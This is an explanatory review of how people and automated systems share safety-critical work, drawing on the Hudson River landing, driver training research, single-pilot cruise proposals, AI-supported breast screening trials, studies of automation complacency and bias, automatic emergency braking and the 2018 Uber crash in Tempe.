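On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls while the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, started the checklist for a double engine failure. They landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes after the collision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2010) recorded that all 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries.

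The crew had time for only about a third of the checklist, which Airbus had written for a failure at cruising height, so they had to decide for themselves which tasks to drop. According to the NTSB's findings, in a copy held by the FAA (2025), the checklist's section on landing on water did not match the separate checklist for water landings. The NTSB also found that training on the visual illusions and touchdown technique would have prepared the crew better. Both pilots told investigators that the river was the safest choice from their height, speed and position. The investigation agreed, according to the summary *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*.

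Investigators also had pilots fly the emergency in a simulator. When the pilots turned back to LaGuardia immediately, about half the attempts reached a runway. When one waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened, the aircraft crashed. Software that recognised the failure at once might therefore have saved the aircraft as well as the passengers. But turning back would have risked a crash in a crowded part of the city.

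The A320's automation also helped. Its computers stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall and the aircraft drops. This protection needs electrical power, and Sullenberger kept it fully working by switching on a small generator in the tail long before the checklist called for it. The protection was valuable on the approach because the aircraft was flying so slowly. Sullenberger had trouble holding his intended speed, which the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* attributes to the number of things he had to do at once.

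In the last seconds, the same protection worked against Sullenberger. Pilots raise the nose just before touchdown to soften the landing, and FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* reports that the computers inhibited this manoeuvre when he pulled back on the stick. The NTSB wanted pilots to learn about this in training. The flight shows human adaptability, but the pilots were flying a machine that guarded them against one kind of mistake. They were also lucky that, as the NTSB noted, the aircraft carried equipment for long flights over water, including slides that doubled as rafts, although this flight did not require it.

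One success does not show how often people adapt well. In February 2015, a TransAsia turboprop lost power in one engine just after leaving Taipei. The captain shut down the working engine, and 43 people died. This crew and the one that succeeded had both trained for engine failures, and both had a few minutes at most to act.

### Why training has done less for drivers

Driving courses mostly do not reduce crashes, which suggests that training alone does not make operators safe. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 24 randomised trials of courses for licensed drivers, many of whom had bad records. Those offered a course had 2% fewer crashes, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% fewer to 1% more. An effect that small, if it exists, would hardly change the number of people hurt.

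Courses for beginners have done no better. Around 1980, researchers in DeKalb County, Georgia, randomly assigned about 16,000 school pupils to an intensive course, a basic one or none. The intensive course produced no lasting fall in crashes, and it helped pupils get their licences sooner, which put more teenagers on the road. Roberts and Kwan reviewed three such trials in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (2001) and warned that these courses might increase the number of teenagers who crash.

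In a Californian trial with about 5,000 new drivers, which the US road safety agency published in 2016, young men who took a short computer course in spotting hidden hazards had about 24% fewer crashes over the next year. Young women did not benefit, and there was no clear effect for the whole group, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Under graduated licensing, beginners first drive with an experienced adult. They may then drive alone, but not late at night or with several young passengers, and they get a full licence only after a further period. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies and found that crashes among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15% in the first year of a scheme. The studies were not randomised, but they consistently found reductions in crashes.

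Part of that gain comes from 16-year-olds driving less, and some of the risk may only be delayed. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared American states over two decades. Stricter schemes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. Some teenagers may wait to get a licence until 18, when the restrictions no longer apply, and so miss the supervised practice. There is good evidence that the schemes protect the youngest drivers, but much weaker evidence that they produce better drivers.

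The contrast with airlines suggests what effective training needs. Airlines select their pilots and can dismiss them, while most adults expect to get a driving licence. Pilots get feedback from instructors, colleagues and the aircraft's recorded data, but drivers who look at their phones and arrive safely learn that doing so is safe. Pilots are tested throughout their careers, whereas drivers usually pass one test near the start. That test shows what they can do in front of an examiner, but many crashes depend on what drivers choose to do alone. Airlines also pay for the training and the pilots' time, so training can last for days and recur every year. Nobody has tested these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. But a company that wants to keep a human operator safe should expect to pay for something closer to the airline's system than to a driving course.

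### One pilot at the controls in cruise

A second pilot is expensive, and manufacturers have asked whether a flight needs both pilots at the controls the whole time. EASA explains that European rules require two pilots at their stations in all airline jets. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, both would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but one would fly alone in cruise while the other slept. Flying an entire trip with one pilot is a separate and more distant idea.

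*Cathay and Airbus working on single pilot ops for long-haul cruise* (Thomas, 2021) described a plan to have the Airbus A350 approved for single-pilot operation during long-haul cruise from 2025. The longest flights carry four pilots, who take turns to rest, and an airline that needed fewer would save a lot of money. The autopilot already does most of the flying in cruise. AVweb's *Airbus, Cathay Pacific Developing Single-Pilot Long-Haul System* reported that the new cockpit would monitor the pilot's condition and could carry out an emergency descent by itself.

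The manufacturers' better argument is about fatigue. Pilots are already allowed to nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, which leaves a colleague effectively alone. A longer sleep away from the flight deck might leave them more alert for the landing, when they are needed most. If the survey on microsleeps is even roughly right, flights now often have two tired pilots at the controls instead of one rested one. In *RCO Update*, an article for the largest pilots' union, Francis (2025) quotes a union lawyer's reply to Airbus that countries with tired pilots should improve their rest rules.

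The unions make their fullest case in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper by IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA, the international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers. They argue that a second pilot catches errors, shares the work in an emergency and takes over if the first falls ill, and that no automation yet does all of this. They add that new pilots learn much of the job by working beside experienced ones. If one of the two sleeps through much of the cruise, the flight loses a check on errors, and new pilots may never learn some of the skills they need.

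The study that EASA commissioned from Dutch and German aerospace researchers is a better guide than unions protecting jobs or manufacturers selling aircraft. The study, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments, in which one pilot flew alone for up to about 150 minutes.

Some results favoured the manufacturers. Crews dealt with an engine fire as well during a single-pilot period as at other times, and the lone pilot's workload stayed comfortable in the experiment on fatigue. The pilots who had just woken showed no measurable loss of performance. But few crews took part, and other research finds that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. Most pilots in the experiment on failures found it hard to keep to the planned recovery period before the second pilot rejoined the work.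 Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again, partly because one of them had gone so long without following the flight.

A pilot who was alone when a passenger fell ill chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew noticed the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this kind of cross-check by a second pilot.

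Illness was another problem. In an earlier simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's incapacity. A colleague can also ask questions if something seems odd. Sensors that track the eyes or heart are not yet as reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly incapacitated. The lone pilot also could not leave the seat, but healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more often than once every two and a half hours.

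Rutten and colleagues concluded that the proposal could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots, which does not establish that it is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of some of the new systems, and EASA says the study took the current cockpit as its starting point. The financial case also looked weak, because the researchers expected no savings unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign of that.

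EASA has since turned to testing "smart cockpit" equipment with two pilots still at the controls. In January 2025 it moved its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. Testing with two pilots first makes sense, because a system meant to detect a sick pilot or a wrong decision can build a record while a second person is there to catch its failures. At the 2025 assembly of the UN's aviation agency, supporters of reduced crews made no proposal, which Francis credits to the unions' preparation.

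In September 2026 the US FAA withdrew permissions that let one pilot fly some Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with the rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later its administrator supported looking for another way to allow such flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). These aircraft are far smaller than an A350, but the noncompliance is relevant because a reduced airline crew would also depend on pilots following strict conditions with no colleague watching.

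Airline unions still consider the matter unsettled despite the European delay. On 6 December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign, bringing in cabin crew, ground staff and air traffic controllers. The ITF accepts more automation and AI in the cockpit as long as two pilots remain there to use it (*Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

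## The case for combining person and machine, as in breast screening

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so that one can catch a cancer the other overlooks. They still miss some cancers, and many countries are short of radiologists, so researchers have tested whether software can do part of the reading.

The main argument for sharing a task is that people and machines make mistakes on different cases, so together they can do better than either alone. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a test with 95 cancers. Fifteen were missed by at least one of the radiologists who read first, and eight were missed by the software. Seven of the software's eight misses were distinct masses, compared with seven of the radiologists' 15. Four of the radiologists' misses appeared as uneven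 density, and the software missed none of these. The test is too small to show how often radiologists and software miss different cancers.

A larger study gives a better idea of how much the mistakes overlap. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The software flagged 54% of the cancers, while the first human reader flagged 44%. But it flagged only 25% of the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after radiologists have cleared the mammogram. If the mistakes were independent, it would have flagged about 54% of the interval cancers too, though some of these were probably not yet visible to anyone. The drop is similar to the one from 80% to 30% in the invented example of a second check, but catching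 a quarter of the cancers that people miss is still a large gain.

Recalling every woman whom either reader suspects would also cause more false alarms, but dividing the work between them can avoid this. In a retrospective test reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, software passed the mammograms it rated as normal and helped radiologists with the rest. Together they found 89.8% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist and 84.6% for the software. They also had fewer false alarms than either had alone.

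### Who acts first and who decides

People and machines can share a task in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Who acts first | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises a person | Either, depending on when the person sees the advice | The person can overrule the machine |
| The machine replaces one of two readers | Both read separately | Neither, and a meeting of radiologists settles disagreements |
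| The machine clears the easy cases alone | The machine | Nobody checks the cases it clears |
| The machine steps in when a person errs | The person | The machine can act against the person's decision or send it for review |

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, tested replacing one of two radiologists with AI. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with a 95% confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. The AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, with an interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. The remaining radiologist therefore seems to have added about 6% to the number of cancers the AI found alone.

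The same trial also used the software as an extra check after two radiologists, who could not see its results. Any mammogram above a set risk score went to the radiologists' meeting even if both had cleared it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This saves no reading time, but it can only add to the cancers that people find. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that routine screening in Aberdeen found 106 cancers among 10,889 women, and that AI support led to the diagnosis of 11 more.

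### The Swedish trial

The best evidence for sharing the work between person and machine comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

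The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For mammograms with a score of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists had instructions to examine the images themselves before turning the marks on, and to recall any woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist made every final decision.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) gives the final results. The table combines these results with counts from the earlier paper and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

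| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. They made 83 more recalls, close to the number of extra cancers, so false alarms hardly increased.

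The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The trial was designed to show only that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did so.

The rise in the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed in that time. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, in which case those women had treatment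 they did not need. Reassuringly, the software did not increase detection of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

MASAI partly tested replacement, because about nine in ten mammograms were read by one radiologist instead of two. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram. But the results don't show that this radiologist was necessary, because the trial had no group in which the software worked alone. They also don't show how much of the gain came from the marks, the risk scores or the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, so the results may not apply to people who learn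 the job using the software.

Results from routine screening are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, with about the same recall rate. PRAIM did not assign women at random, but its size makes it less likely that the Swedish result was a fluke.

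### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

A Spanish trial called AITIC went further and let the same software clear low-risk mammograms with no human reader. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes the trial, which applied both this method and ordinary double reading to the same 31,301 women.

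The method reduced radiologists' reading by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The software cannot find a cancer in a mammogram it clears, so the gain must have come from the remaining third of mammograms, which radiologists read with the software's help. AITIC therefore fully automated the easy cases and assisted radiologists with the harder ones.

Recalls rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, and the method failed the trial's test of whether recalls stayed within an acceptable margin. For every 1,000 women, it recalled about seven more and found one more cancer. Ordinary double reading in the trial also recalled between seven and eight women for each cancer found, so the additional recalls found cancer at about the usual rate. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how a screening programme weighs finding one more cancer against calling back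 six more healthy women. The increases in both recalls and cancers found came from standard mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays, both stayed about the same, while the amount of reading still fell by 65.5%.

Two radiologists also read every woman's mammogram in AITIC in the ordinary way, so they could still catch a cancer that the software had cleared. A programme that adopted the method would lose that protection. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, says in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that neither the American nor the European approval covers this use.

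### When the pair does worse than the machine

The screening trials compare a person and a machine with two people. Beating the machine alone is a harder test, and across many tasks the pair usually fails it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people, AI and the two together. The combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

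The result depended mainly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One research team found both results using the same experimental design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
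| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely spot a fake review has little basis for judging when the AI is wrong, so they overrule it when it is right.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the finding is strong evidence against using a better machine merely as an adviser, but weak evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance, and their average result was slightly positive but too uncertain to establish a benefit. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options. Most safety checks are choices of this second kind, such as whether to recall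 a woman or pass her mammogram.

### Why good advice did not help radiologists

An experiment with chest X-rays shows in more detail how people can fail to benefit from advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose past cases with and without an AI's estimate of the chance of disease. The researchers also varied whether radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They judged each diagnosis against a standard set by five experienced chest specialists.

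The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined its estimates with theirs was more accurate still, so each had information the other lacked. Yet showing radiologists the AI's estimates did not make them more accurate on average, even though their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The advice made them more accurate when the AI's estimated probability of disease was near zero and less accurate when it was in the middle range.

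To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how people combine two sources of evidence:

log odds after advice = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds before advice

Log odds are another way of writing a probability. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to their own knowledge. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and wrongly treated it as independent even though both were based on the same X-ray.

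Suppose a disease is present in 10% of patients, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that triples the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 25%. The probability is still 25%, because both estimates rest on the same evidence. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence triples the odds again to 1 to 1, or 50%, and so becomes more likely to diagnose the disease even though the AI rated it unlikely.

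The best policy in the experiment gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. The radiologists had only brief training with this AI, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that many more cases would suit an assisted radiologist if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. Better training might therefore make AI advice worthwhile in more cases. Paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

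The MASAI trial may have avoided part of the problem by having radiologists examine each mammogram before turning on the software's marks. It also used the software to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram, which doesn't require a radiologist to weigh the software's advice. Neither feature prevents every mistake, since wrong advice has misled radiologists in other experiments.

### As the machines improve

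If a pair gains most when the person is better than the machine, those gains should become rarer as AI improves. Later work broadly supports this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. This shortfall is somewhat larger than in the earlier analysis, but the studies are too different to treat the increase as a trend. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though the experiments also differed in other ways that may explain this.

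Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared ways of dividing work between people and AI. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in 2024. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and passed the uncertain statements to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for those statements added almost nothing. The policy also beat leaving every statement to the AI, so the people still improved the results.

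In an August 2026 revision, they estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best policy would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be barely more accurate than full automation. The estimate uses the earlier human results and covers one fact-checking task. Results could differ on tasks where people have information that the machine lacks. In the X-ray experiment, for example, clinical history improved radiologists' accuracy. But a hospital could also give that history to the AI, so this advantage may not last.

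Doctors may already be worse than AI at diagnosis from written cases. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis with AI. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. In a study that Microsoft published in October 2026, AI also outscored physicians on simulated cases.

Written and simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as examining a frightened patient or noticing that an answer doesn't make sense. Even so, GPT-4's 18-point lead over doctors working without it is hard to dismiss. If the pattern in the pooled experiments holds here, a physician who can overrule the system would do better than a physician without it but worse than the system alone. Anyone who wants to keep the physician in charge of these diagnoses for the sake of accuracy should therefore compare the pair with the system alone, as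 well as with the physician alone.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking combines driver and machine without requiring the driver to judge the machine's output. A camera or radar measures how fast the car is closing on whatever is ahead. If a collision is imminent, the system usually sounds a warning. It then brakes if the driver does nothing, or adds force if the driver brakes too gently. In many cars, the driver can override it by steering or pressing the accelerator.

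Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety measured the effect in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017). She compared American cars that had these systems with cars of the same models whose buyers had not chosen them. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking had 50% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and 56% fewer such crashes with injuries. A warning alone reduced the crashes by 27%. The cars differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that much of the benefit comes from letting the machine brake when a warning would be too late.

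Automatic braking has remained effective as it has become standard equipment, so its measured benefit doesn't seem to come only from careful drivers choosing to pay for it. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US government, reported in 2025 that automatic braking prevented 46% of these crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

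The system has limits. In Cicchino's 2017 study, cars with automatic braking were themselves hit from behind 20% more often, perhaps because they stopped more sharply. In a 2022 study, she found that versions designed to detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27%, but found no benefit on unlit roads at night. Drivers also struggle to see people on those roads, so the system helps least in some of the cases they find hardest.

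Automatic braking keeps drivers in practice because it does none of the ordinary driving. The driver still judges distances and brakes many times on every trip, while the system may not intervene for months. If it misses a hazard, the driver is already watching the road with the controls in hand and doesn't have to take over. With partial automation, the system does the ordinary driving and the driver has to step in when it fails.

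Drivers could still become careless because they expect the car to save them. Researchers in Munich found in the 1980s that taxis with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during hard braking, crashed about as often as taxis without them. The drivers with anti-lock brakes also took more risks. Automatic emergency braking may encourage some of the same behaviour, but crash rates still fell by about half, and that figure already includes the effect of any extra risks drivers took.

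## Whether people can watch over a reliable machine

Unlike automatic emergency braking, partial automation needs a person to notice the machine's errors. Even someone with the necessary skill can miss them by not looking or by trusting the machine over their own judgement.

### Failures that people miss

Most later work builds on an experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a simple computer flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges for faults. The participants had to catch the faults that the software missed.

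An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes this set-up with 24 people. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For half the participants, the software always caught the same number, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it switched between the two every ten minutes. People whose software kept switching caught about 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose software stayed constant caught only about a third. The difference was clear within about 20 minutes, although the researchers had told everyone that the software was not fully reliable.

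Participants who checked the gauges more closely did not do measurably worse at steering or managing fuel. This is evidence against the explanation that the others were sensibly attending to the tasks that needed them more, as their instructions encouraged. People whose software had constant reliability also did about equally badly whether it missed two of 16 faults or seven. Seven is nearly half, and rarely checking software that misses so many faults is complacent.

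In the same research, however, people caught nearly all the failures when watching the gauges was their only task. Lapses therefore depend on what else a person has to do, though a half-hour session on one task provides little evidence about a whole shift. The software also failed at least a dozen times an hour, far more often than any machine people would call reliable.

### When errors become rare

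People are more likely to miss a target when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

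People searching pictures for tools miss more of them when tools are rare, even though the tools are no harder to see. After many pictures without one, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Some of the misses are hasty answers. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that letting people correct their last answer removed most of the effect, but Wolfe's team found that the effect persisted in harder searches.

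Trained professionals also miss more when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When some of them read the same images in a test where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

This creates a problem for a human backstop, because improving a machine makes its errors rarer and so harder for a person to catch. But a lower human catch rate need not make the pair less safe. Suppose that, in the invented example of a second check, the person's catch rate drops from 80% to 30% as the machine improves:

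| Machine misses | Person catches | Pair misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% |
| 2% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.35% |

If the machine improves only modestly, the person and machine together miss more than before. Once the machine alone misses less than 1%, the pair misses less than before even if the person catches nothing. Complacency is therefore most dangerous when the machine is good enough that people stop checking it but not yet good enough to work alone.

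### Taking over after a failure

A person who notices a failure still has to work out what to do. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that recommends actions. Some people decided for themselves, while others left part or all of the decision to the program. When the program failed, the people who had relied on it most took longer to decide. They also understood the situation less well, even though they had seen the relevant information. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively receiving information instead of working through it.

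Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated so well that it hid the signs of the power loss, so the pilots didn't notice and weren't prepared to take over. When it stopped compensating, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered control.

Leaving people some of the work may help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) tested twelve professional pilots, who had to follow a target, monitor a display and fire weapons. In one condition, a computer handled the weapons entirely. In another, it found and identified each target but left part of the job to the pilot. The pilots always did the monitoring by hand, and they responded faster on it when the computer did only part of the weapons task.

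In 2014 researchers in Germany and the United States pooled 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. As machines did more, routine work improved, with a rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1, but performance after a breakdown got worse, with a correlation of −0.34. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of those found a decline. The researchers found no middle level of automation that gave the benefits without the risk.

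The losses seemed much larger when the machine went from analysing information to recommending or choosing an action. Across that step, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. A boundary there is plausible, because someone who still has to choose an action needs to understand the situation. But the figure appears to come from only two experiments, both from the same Berlin laboratory, which is too little evidence to decide how a control room should be designed.

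Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students doing unfamiliar tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about such research because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They did not find the trade-off in their own work with licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. Experienced operators have colleagues, procedures and a good understanding of the plant, any of which might protect them. The laboratory results establish that people can fall out of the loop, but the size of the effect has to be measured in each kind of work.

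### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can be harder to prevent than inattention, because the person may look at the evidence and still follow the machine. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch studied this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, a computer aid offered a diagnosis, which participants could check against the system's readings. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of people had accepted a wrong diagnosis.

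Most of those people had not checked enough readings. But Manzey and colleagues found that others looked at a reading that contradicted the aid and either dismissed it or failed to take it in. Requiring people to open every relevant screen would therefore prevent only some of the errors. People changed their behaviour more after experiencing the aid's failures than after experiencing its successes, which suggests that training should include failures.

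In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a standard category for how suspicious it looked. They believed an AI system had suggested a category for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
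|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the best group chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. However, no radiologists read the mammograms without suggestions. The two columns also cover different mammograms, and some of the gap may exist because the cases with wrong suggestions were harder. Choosing the wrong category is not the same as missing a cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

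The radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that their answers would not affect a patient, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, which should have made the radiologists suspicious, whereas months of good advice from a real system might make them more trusting. The study is convincing evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it doesn't establish how often this would happen in a clinic.

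A newer experiment makes a fairer comparison, because some trainees saw a case with a good estimate while others saw the same case with a bad one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast cases with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The ten junior trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with good estimates, but only 45.3% with bad ones. For cases of cancer, the rate fell from 92% to 48%. The ten senior trainees' rate hardly changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

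The very experienced radiologists in the earlier study seem to have been more vulnerable than these senior trainees, but the tasks differed. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues described each scan in words instead of showing it, and they made the bad estimates wrong by at least 33 percentage points. A trainee who knew the subject could spot the contradiction between the description and the estimate, whereas a radiologist looking at a faint shadow has to decide whether it contradicts the machine at all.

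Experience seems to help, but telling people about the danger may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which bad advice from an AI model misled doctors who had been trained to use AI. He rates the evidence on automation bias as suggestive because it comes from single or limited studies. Bad advice also has to be weighed against good advice, which is much more common. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, so any bias it caused did not cancel the benefit.

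### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. Uber relied on one employee in the driver's seat to take over if the car made a mistake.

The NTSB's 2019 report found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it discarded the history of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had added a one-second delay to prevent needless braking, so the warning sounded with only 0.2 seconds left.

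The employee had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. A camera faced the driver's seat, but Uber rarely checked the recordings.

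The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled that system while its own software was driving and relied on a person to guard against errors. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

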